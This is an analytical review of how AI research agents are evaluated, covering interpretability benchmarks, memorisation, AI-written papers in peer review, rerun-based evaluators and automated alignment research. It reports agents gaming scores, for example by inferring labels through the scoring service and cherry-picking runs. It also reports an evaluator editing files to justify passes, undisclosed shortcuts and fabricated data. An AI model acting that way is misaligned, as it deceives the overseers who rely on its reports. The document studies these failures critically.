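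The problem is larger in the entity-tracking circuit. Its published analysis labels 40 heads in Llama-7B as value fetchers, which should attend to the object in the requested box and copy its name. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 gave their highest attention to the correct object more than half the time. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of cases, which fits the label well. Head 24.5 did so in only 17%, and in 66% of cases its output most strongly promoted a wrong object from the prompt. The test still rewards an agent for calling both heads value fetchers, even though they behave differently.

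Even the name movers do more than their label implies. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified heads by their weights instead of their behaviour on one task. It confirmed that the three name movers copy names and the two negative name movers suppress them, but found that all five also carry out many other relations. Another 21 heads in GPT-2 small copy names, and Wang and colleagues had identified only six of them. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), the source of the coloured-objects circuit, describes part of the indirect object circuit as a general procedure for copying from a list of options. "Copies the recipient's name" and "copies whichever option has not been ruled out" could both correctly describe the same head, at different levels of generality.

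The mechanism may also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect object prompt. The circuits depended heavily on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. The same head could receive different signals in different kinds of prompt. An agent that uses a different mix of prompts from the original researchers might therefore correctly describe a different mechanism.

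If an agent also had to find the circuit, it might not find the published one, because a task may have several. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that only requires copying an earlier token. The connections differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare, and even between repeated extractions under the same conditions. Yet the circuits did the same computation. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found a similar problem in very small networks, where several circuits, and several interpretations of one circuit, met the usual standards of evidence. A mismatch with the published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the agent is wrong.

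### Reciting and guessing the answer

Agreement with a published circuit can also be misleading, because the model may have seen the paper in training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the indirect object circuit, with no tools or web access. In the answer they published, Claude correctly listed all 16 heads in five of the six groups, by layer and number, and described what each group does. It also put two wrong heads among the duplicate token heads. In its notes, it got the task backwards, writing that the model under study should predict the repeated name. Claude could hardly have made that mistake if it had worked out the head numbers from the task, so this looks like recall.

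GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, though less accurately, which creates another possible leak. The agent's summary of head 9.9 begins with the head's layer and number. If the judge is given those, it could match the head to its published role from memory, regardless of the description.

A researcher who read only the transcripts would probably have missed the memorisation and concluded that the agent was working from its data. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations did not use the paper's terminology, although the one-shot baseline once called head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the circuit perfectly, even though the underlying model could list nearly all of it when asked.

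A model can also guess an answer it has never read. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no confirmed information, but proposed that some heads bind each object to its box, others carry this information forward, others process the question, and late heads retrieve the object. This broadly matches the published account, although Claude placed the late heads in layers 8 to 11, whereas the value fetchers in Llama-7B are in layers 14 to 29. But the judge scores only the heads' functions, and the agent is told which heads to describe, so a good guess about the general algorithm could still earn marks.

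Small, well-studied tasks make guessing easier because they have few plausible answers. Khan and colleagues avoided published answers by taking their labels from known programs, though an agent can still guess a simple program from its examples. When an agent is given only a paper's claim to reproduce, as in Mechanist, the model can still recall how the claim was originally tested.

*Autonomous Research Agents* identifies contamination, meaning test answers in the training data, as a particular threat to benchmarks built on published papers. Agents with web access can also look up the answer during the test, which Haklay and colleagues ruled out. Comparing an agent's performance on papers published before and after its model's training data ends can help detect contamination. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, made this comparison separately for easy,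 medium and hard tasks and found no strong sign of memorisation. The comparison was coarse because each category had few tasks and the cutoff dates were approximate. This kind of comparison would not work for the six circuits, since all of the analyses appeared between 2022 and 2024, before Claude Opus 4.1.

A more direct check is to withhold the data. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers gave an agent a paper's reference and main claim and asked it for the effect size without showing it the dataset. They flagged any study for which the agent's answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published value. Haklay and colleagues could have done something similar by giving Claude only the prompts and head numbers, then scoring its guesses with the same judge. Subtracting that score from the agent's would show how much the experiments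 contributed. Newer models would probably guess better, partly because the appendix to Haklay and colleagues' paper lists every head in all six circuits along with its published role.

### Mixing noise into the results

Haklay and colleagues instead tested whether the systems rely on their data by corrupting it. They took the real output of each tool, shuffled its values at random, and gave the agent and the baseline a mixture of the two:

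$\text{noisy result} = (1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$

At $\alpha = 0$ the result is real, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is fully shuffled. For the logit lens, for example, the shuffle assigns the right probabilities to the wrong tokens. If the systems were only recalling the circuit from memory, noise should hardly affect their scores. The team ran both systems on the GPT-2 small indirect object circuit with $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, three times each.

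Accuracy changed little up to a noise level of 0.7, then fell sharply for both systems. The fall shows that both were using the data, because reciting from memory alone would have given the same answers at every noise level. But memory may still have contributed. At high noise the results are misleading, and a model might follow them even if it would have relied on memory when the data were merely unclear.

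The flat stretch has two possible explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish them. Claude may have filled in the answer from memory, or it may have recovered the real pattern despite the noise. Recovery is more feasible than an $\alpha$ of 0.6 or 0.7 might suggest. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the recipient's name. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the name keeps at least $0.4 \times 0.87 \approx 0.35$, while some random token gets about $0.6 \times 0.87 \approx 0.52$. In one prompt, the random token looks more important. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the false peak moves while the recipient's name keeps a sizeable share, so comparing ten prompts shows which one is real. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the name's share can fall to about 0.09, which makes the pattern much harder to spot.

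Repeating the test on a circuit that the model cannot have read about would help. If accuracy stayed flat up to 0.7 there too, recovery would be the better explanation. Testers could also give the agent real results under the wrong head number, such as a duplicate token head's results labelled as head 9.9. An agent working from memory would still call head 9.9 a name mover. Zhang and Li ran a similar test with edited gene data, and many agents gave the remembered answer.

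### Swapping heads instead of asking experts

The last part of the paper proposes a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team makes two exchanges for each pair of heads. One exchanges the key and query weights (KQ), which determine where a head looks, and the other exchanges the value and output weights (OV), which determine what it writes. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is the average effect of the two:

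$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the exchange. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The team measured it for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples of the circuit's task.

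A silhouette score then measures how tight the groups are. For head $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and let $b_i$ be its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$

which runs from −1 to 1. A head with $a_i = 0.1$ and $b_i = 0.2$ scores 0.5. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads:

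| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
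| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The greater-than circuit is missing because the measure covers only attention heads, and all eight of its heads belong to one published group.

Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, so their groups reflect something about how the heads work. On average, their groups score lower than the published groups except on coloured objects, where even the published groups score barely above zero. The agent scores slightly higher than the one-shot baseline on the two indirect object circuits and slightly lower on the other three. On most circuits, scores vary more from run to run than between the two systems. Choosing its own experiments therefore gave the agent no clear advantage on this measure either.

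In the entity tracking row, the individual tests showed that many value fetchers do not behave as described. The agent's best grouping still scored −0.09, far below the published 0.17. The agent may well have been right about particular heads, but it did not use those observations to produce a better account of the circuit.

To check the measure, the team computed its rank correlation with component assignment accuracy across runs. The correlation was 0.74 for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, between 0.32 and 0.51 for three of the others, and only 0.03 for Pythia-160M. The low Pythia-160M figure may be partly because four of the seven published groups in that circuit contain a single head. A head on its own has no distance to the rest of its group, so it is usually given a score of 0. The check is somewhat circular, since it tests a substitute for published groupings by its agreement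 with published groupings.

The distance between two heads can be small even when they do different things. This happens when neither head affects the output much, because exchanging them changes little. It can also happen when the exchange disables a name mover and backup heads compensate. The distance can also be large for two heads that do the same job in different layers, because they may fail after an exchange if each depends on the form that information takes in its own layer.

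The result can also depend on whether weights are exchanged or copied. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared exchanging the weights of two whole layers with copying one layer's weights over the other's. Exchanging never changed the output more than copying did, since both original layers still run. In Qwen3-8B the two tests also identified different layers as redundant, and removing the layers chosen by exchange did several times less damage than removing those chosen by copying. In Llama-3.1-8B the choice of test made no difference to the damage. Haklay and colleagues use only exchanges, so it would be worth checking whether their groupings keep the same order when one head's weights replace the other's.

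The most important limit of the measure is that the agent's explanations do not affect the score. An agent could group the name movers correctly, describe them as detecting punctuation, and still get the same score. A researcher can use the measure to choose the most coherent of several runs, which is useful when the runs vary this much, but someone still has to test whether the description is true. Memorisation also remains a problem, because an agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 small without running an experiment would score 0.21, equal to the best result of either system.

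## Judging an agent's paper by peer review and by rerunning its experiments

Comparing an agent's findings with published ones works only if somebody has already answered the question. For a new question, experts can peer-review the agent's paper as they would a human's, or an evaluator can rerun the experiments. At least one paper written entirely by AI has passed peer review despite a flaw that its reviewers could hardly have found without the code.

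### How the AI Scientist got a paper through review

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and several universities, takes a broad topic and produces a finished machine-learning paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its four phases. The system proposes ideas and drops any that closely resemble existing papers, then runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it.

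The experiments form a tree. Each node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots. If the code crashes or a vision model finds a fault in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may try to repair it in a new node. A language model compares the working nodes, and the system builds on the most promising one. The search moves from a working prototype to tuning, then to the main experiments, and finally to tests that remove parts of the method to see what each contributes.

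In early 2025, Yamada, Lange and colleagues submitted papers written by their AI system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). The workshop sought negative and unexpected results. The system generated about 40 ideas, and the team picked three. The system ran each idea several times, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each without editing the text, code or results. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in all. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of them, but not which.

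One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45%. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not reach the threshold. The version of the system in the 2026 article writes its code with Claude Sonnet 4, which came out after the workshop, so even older models produced the top-scoring paper.

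### What one acceptance is worth

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance was

$1 - (1 - 0.7)^3 \approx 0.97$

Even if each of the three papers had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 66% of the time. One success in three is therefore weak evidence of how good the system's papers usually are. Yamada and colleagues also did some of the hardest work themselves by choosing the ideas and the best run of each. In other studies, agents have often failed to tell a good result from a bad one. The team acknowledges that it wanted to know whether the system could get one paper through review, not how often it would.

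Peer review is also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analyse the first experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the second:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
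|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Two committees that each accepted a share $p$ of papers at random would disagree on $2p(1-p)$ of them. In 2021 $p$ was 0.227, which gives 35%, so the real committees agreed more often than chance, but not by much. In many of the split decisions, the committee members who responded to a survey said the paper was borderline.

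Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score reflects the paper. They split the score that reviewer $j$ gives paper $i$ into three parts:

$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$

Here $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers agree on, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. Their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so about half of the variation left after correcting for generosity came from personal opinion. Seven years later, the scores of accepted papers had no correlation with their citation counts, while the scores of rejected papers did. The 2014 reviewers were evidently better at spotting weak papers than at identifying the best ones.

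These figures do not apply directly to the workshop. NeurIPS accepts about a quarter of submissions, while a second workshop committee accepting 70% would probably have accepted the AI Scientist's paper too. The workshop's high acceptance rate is a bigger reason for caution than the inconsistency.

### A flaw outside the manuscript

The accepted paper tested whether a neural network handles new combinations of familiar parts better if training penalises large changes in its representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help on made-up arithmetic expressions. The reviewers liked the clear negative result but asked for tests on other architectures and a better explanation of the idea.

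When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. The network could get the repeated expressions right from memory, so the test could have missed a real benefit from the penalty. The manuscript was also unclear about where the penalty applied. The code applied it to the input embeddings, but the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it as acting on the network's hidden state.

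Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a reader misses without the logs and code. They ran the AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory, on an invented task, and had a language model look for four kinds of methodological flaw. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. In five runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, and some of the resulting papers did not disclose this. Both systems also tended to choose which experiment to report by its test results, even when its training and validation results were weak.

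AI reviewers can reduce the work of reading papers. The AAAI conference gave one AI review to each of 22,977 submissions in less than a day, and participants surveyed in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. But several AI reviewers are less useful than several people because they repeat each other more. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of the points they raised, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans.

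An AI reviewer can also match human accuracy while making different mistakes. The AI Scientist's own reviewer, built on o4-mini, reads the PDF and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues compared it with the NeurIPS committees of 2021 using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers:

| | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
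|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

The two judged different sets of papers, but the automated reviewer looks far more lenient. The team uses that reviewer's scores to support its claim that the AI Scientist's papers get better with newer models. That trend may well be real, but we can't tell from the scores whether the experiments behind the papers also improved.

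### An evaluator that runs the code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an evaluator for interpretability research that does not rely on the paper alone. One of the authors is Chenhao Tan, who had named reviewing agents' work as the new bottleneck. The evaluator, MechEvalAgent, runs on Claude Code as it was in early 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. It receives the project's plan, code, data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. Separate agents then go through a checklist of pass-or-fail items:

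| Dimension | What must hold for a pass |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results, the code follows the plan, the effects are not trivial, the main choices have reasons, the main results come with error bars or statistical tests, and the project follows its instructions |
| Reproducibility | The code runs, computes what it should and contains no redundant or irrelevant blocks, and a fresh run gives the same conclusions and numbers within 5% |
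| Generalisability | The finding holds for at least one example in a new model and one new input, and any new method works on a similar task |

For the fresh run, a new session of the same model gets the plan and the code but not the report, so it cannot copy the reported numbers. Another agent then compares the two sets of results. To test whether a finding generalises, an agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or input.

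The team evaluated 30 projects. In ten replications, a research agent received the goal and hypothesis of an earlier study, such as the one about Mary and John. In ten open-ended projects, it received only a broad question and some possible methods. One question was how a model detects sarcasm, and another was whether it has a dedicated circuit for uncertainty. The last ten were published projects by human researchers, including the study by Prakash, Shapira and colleagues of how models track characters' beliefs. Each project was also evaluated by one of three human experts, using the same checklist, which included rerunning the code.

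### What counts as a failure

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. These failures don't mean that most of the conclusions were wrong. The reproducibility items cover code that crashes, which agents often fixed in the next block, and code that repeats an earlier block. One of the human projects, the belief-tracking study, failed because a notebook file was missing a closing bracket, though its patching experiment is among the more convincing in the field.

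The coherence figure mostly reflects inadequate statistics. The share of projects without adequate error bars or tests was also 80%, so, rounding aside, every project that failed any coherence item failed this one. Mismatches between plan and code affected 23.3% of projects, and poorly justified choices or conclusions affected the same share. Some of these problems were serious. In the replication of the Mary and John study, the agent reported that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. But when run on its own, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. The circuit that human researchers found in 2022 keeps 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent wrote down a conclusion it remembered from the literature.

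The scoring rule raises the failure rates further. The team ran every evaluation three times, and an item passed only if it passed in all three. Suppose the evaluator wrongly fails a sound item 5% of the time. Over three independent runs, the chance of at least one wrong failure is

$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$

Each reproducibility item is checked in three runs, and one failed run is enough to fail the item. Ten items apply to every project, so if each run wrongly failed an item 5% of the time, independently of the others, a flawless project would fail at least one item 79% of the time. Requiring two failed runs would lower that to 7%. The actual inflation in failures is smaller, because most items got the same verdict in all three runs for over 90% of projects. Still, pass rates rose under a majority vote, and agreement with the human experts reached 89.4%.

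MechEvalAgent tends to be lenient when an item is ambiguous. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, so the team restricted its file access and tracked every change. The strict rule partly offsets the leniency by counting any failure, but it is better suited to choosing what a person should review than to estimating how much research is unsound.

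### Agreement with the human experts

The human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and raised 51 more. Its verdicts matched theirs on more than 80% of items, but the experts passed most items, so a program that passed everything would also have matched them on most items. If each failure is one checklist item, that program would have disagreed with the experts 87 times, compared with 71 for MechEvalAgent (20 failures it missed and 51 it added). Catching 77% of the human-found failures is better evidence that the evaluator works.

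It is harder to say how many of the 51 extra failures are real. MechEvalAgent and the experts agreed on redundant code in only 30–40% of projects, mainly because only MechEvalAgent counted copied blocks as redundant, so some of the 51 are probably disagreements about code tidiness. Others are clearly useful. In a project on unanswerable questions, MechEvalAgent pointed out that removing the circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit matters. The human expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

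People also caught problems that MechEvalAgent missed. In a project on multilingual instructions, the research agent reported one neuron's support value of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, but the value came from translation alone.

To test whether running the code helps, Bai and colleagues tried one version that saw only the report and another that saw the whole project but could not run anything. Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average. This drop exaggerates how much running the code helps, because both versions tended to fail whatever they could not verify, and neither could verify that code runs. A version that passed everything would have agreed with the experts more often. The comparison by Luo and colleagues, 51% against 74%, is probably a better guide to what a reader gains from code and logs.

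All three human experts had helped write the paper. They knew what the checklist was meant to catch, and they also rated MechEvalAgent's explanations, giving them an average of more than 4.7 out of 5. Only one expert evaluated each project, so agreement between experts could not be measured. The Mechanist comparison was stronger in this respect because three experts scored every attempt.

### From 0.66 to 0.72

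One replication was about how GPT-2 completes three-letter acronyms. The research agent identified a circuit and reported a correlation of 0.66 between its logits and the full model's. When MechEvalAgent reran the project, it found an overlapping circuit but a correlation of 0.72. The difference of more than 8% exceeded the 5% tolerance and appeared in all three runs.

The cause was a single line of the research agent's code, which computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples. The agent did not mention this in its report. MechEvalAgent followed the instructions and used the full dataset. The human expert found no problem with the project, and a peer reviewer with only the report would have had no reason to suspect one.

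The agent does not seem to have picked those examples to look good, since the full dataset gave a better result. The more serious problem is how little 20 examples can establish. If each example contributes one pair of values, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation $r$ from $n$ examples is

$\tanh\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \dfrac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$

The 95% confidence interval for $r = 0.66$ with $n = 20$ runs from 0.31 to 0.85. A value of 0.72 is well inside that range, so the rerun does not contradict the original result. The rerun does reveal an undisclosed shortcut and a correlation that was much less certain than it looked. An error bar in the report would have made the uncertainty obvious, but none of the 20 agent projects passed the item on error bars and tests.

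### Agents, people and open questions

The overall pass rates for the three kinds of project are close:

| | Replications | Open-ended | Human projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects with adequate error bars or tests | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the experts | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human evaluation | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

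The human projects' clearest advantage over the agents' is in statistics. All of the generalisability failures came from human projects, but this is weak evidence in the agents' favour because human code was often written for one architecture, while the agents' tasks were not tied to any. The overall rates are not quite comparable either, because the items on following instructions apply only to agents.

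The first row doesn't show that agents handle open-ended questions as well as replications, because the checklist covers only how well a project carries out and reports its plan. It leaves out whether the hypothesis was worth testing and whether the experiment could have refuted it, which are the parts that get harder when the question is vague. The two papers that the original authors rejected in the shadow evaluations might have passed many of the same items.

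MechEvalAgent does save time. It usually took under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

### When a rerun misleads

A rerun can reproduce a paper's results even when the code doesn't use the method the paper describes. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited 96 projects by research agents, after excluding 92 others that lacked the data, code or reports needed for a check. Reruns reproduced the reported results in 33 of the 96, but in eight of those 33 the code did not match the claims. One audited project credited its improvement to a particular technique, but its code used a different one. Rerunning that code would not have revealed the mismatch, so an evaluator also has to compare the code with the report, as MechEvalAgent does.

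A failed rerun is often nobody's fault. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an agent to check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers at the STAI-X 2026 conference. They first asked each paper's authors which results their code should reproduce, with what command and how closely the results should match. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 required no action from the authors, for reasons such as private data or experiments too long for the conference to repeat. Three of the 48 successful checks still needed a correction or an explanation.

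The evaluator can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues mention a case from another conference, ICML 2026, where organisers declared a paper's result incorrect, then found that their rerun had compared runtimes in different units. Human authors can point out such errors, but a research agent's session may be over by the time anyone checks its paper, so its full logs are worth keeping.

Rerunning an experiment can't show whether it answers the question. The circular word count in the personas paper would give the same number every time. Mechanist's ablation of L4.H1 should also give the same result on every rerun, whether that head tracks beliefs or only copies. An evaluator could catch this kind of problem if its checklist also required naming the best rival explanation and the result that explanation predicts for the same experiment.

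## What the results mean for automating alignment research

Rerunning an experiment can confirm an agent's numbers, but someone still has to judge whether the experiment answers the question. A program can measure success on some problems in alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. In two Anthropic studies from 2026, research agents did better than human researchers on tasks scored this way.

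### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main test, the teacher (Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat) labels one of two chat answers as better, often wrongly. The student (Qwen3-4B-Base), which is about eight times larger, learns from those labels. A student that learned them perfectly would also learn the mistakes, so a good method has to draw on what the student already knows.

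The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{teacher}}}$

Each $a$ is an accuracy on test data, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student with 64.6% accuracy has a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

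In the study's main result, two of its authors reached a PGR of 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four published methods, while nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Anthropic has since surpassed Opus 4.6 several times.

The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The human researchers adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. Two people working around the clock for a week would put in only 336 hours. The agents could submit unlimited solutions for scoring, so their 0.97 partly reflects repeated attempts at the same test. Testing the methods on other data is a better check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about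 twice the human result on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

One of the strongest methods, with a PGR of 0.93, borrowed from interpretability. It showed the student each pair of answers in both orders and searched the student's activations for a direction whose reading flipped when the order did. Training then relied more on examples where this direction agreed with the teacher's label. The agent could raise the score without establishing what the direction represents, which would have been the main question in an interpretability study.

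The agents also tried to game the score. They found patterns in the data that revealed the right answer without using the teacher or the student, kept the best-scoring of many random runs, and used the scoring service to work out correct labels. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic detected the cheating and disqualified those entries.

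The gain nearly disappeared when the researchers applied one of the agents' methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that its PGR was 0.78, well below the best. They also suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences was too crude. The trial is therefore a poor test of whether the best method would transfer, but it does show that a method that scores well on small models may not improve a production model.

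The results on fixed workflows seem to conflict. In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow one, because it pushed them into full experiments before they had tested an idea on a small scale. But HyVE's fixed workflow improved its explanations of circuits. Scoring may explain the difference, because an agent with a score soon learns that a plan has failed. An agent explaining a component gets no such signal when it skips the causal test, so HyVE's workflow has to require that test.

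### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each agent read a survey of the literature, wrote a short paper describing its method, and submitted its code to a monitor that checked for cheating. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It could not change its paper after the result came in, so it could not invent a new rationale to fit the result.

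Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the distance to perfect behaviour that the training closes:

$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, $(c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}$. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. This discourages methods that exploit a quirk of one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

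Anthropic's summary reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also held up on tests the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers used that benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so the cleanest evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditing program that played no part in the choice. Petri's audits found less misbehaviour in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

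For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The agents' win is less decisive than it sounds, because the humans could not run or revise their ideas. The agents' result is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. Because the score is a geometric mean, a zero on one benchmark makes the whole score zero, and a researcher who had seen that result could have tried to fix it. Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

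Human ideas did not help as starting points either. In 30 runs, the agents began with a researcher's idea and had to implement it faithfully before changing it. In another 30, they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, and giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference. But in the weak-to-strong study, agents did much better when each began from a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to say why the results differed.

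The agents could do without an additional idea from one person, but they still drew on human research. Both groups of agents read the same survey of published work, and their methods closely followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals used versions of one published approach. Without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%, although the researchers ran each condition only once.

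Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 spend about 60 hours creating training data for a production-grade model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more promising than the result on Sonnet 4, but here Petri provided both the score to optimise and the final measurement. Success on the ten chosen failures is also weak evidence about other failures that Anthropic's full training might also have reduced.

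### Teams that share their results

In both studies, the agents posted findings and code to a shared forum for other agents to build on. Removing the forum cut the sycophancy result from 23.3% to 17.1%, though each figure again comes from a single run. The forum could also spread bad practices.

In a study described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents working towards a common goal found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore miss problems that appear only when the agents work together.

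Chen and colleagues' monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Strict rules and code checks may have kept cheating rare, or the monitor may have missed some of it, since it ran on the same model as the agents.

In the acronym replication, one undisclosed line of code computed a correlation on only 20 examples. If an agent shared that code, every agent that built on it would inherit the shortcut without intending to cheat. Their results might then agree with one another, and interpretability teams would have a harder time noticing the problem because they could mistake the agreement for replication.

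### People had already written the score

Claude Opus 4.8 also powered the agents in the shadow evaluations, which wrote two papers that the original authors rejected. The same model beat every human idea submitted when it had a score to improve. The scaffolds and topics also differed, so the score can't explain the whole difference, but it removed the decisions on which the other agents had failed. An agent with a score doesn't have to decide whether a result is interesting or whether a negative result is final; it tries something else if the score is low and time remains.

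Somebody had to create that number from a much vaguer aim. These are some of the definitions that Chen and colleagues chose:

| Aim | What the benchmarks look for |
|---|---|
| Less deception | Does the model, under pressure, assert things it privately knows are false? |
| Less sycophancy | Does it abandon the truth to match what a user believes? |
| Less power seeking | Does it take covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need? |
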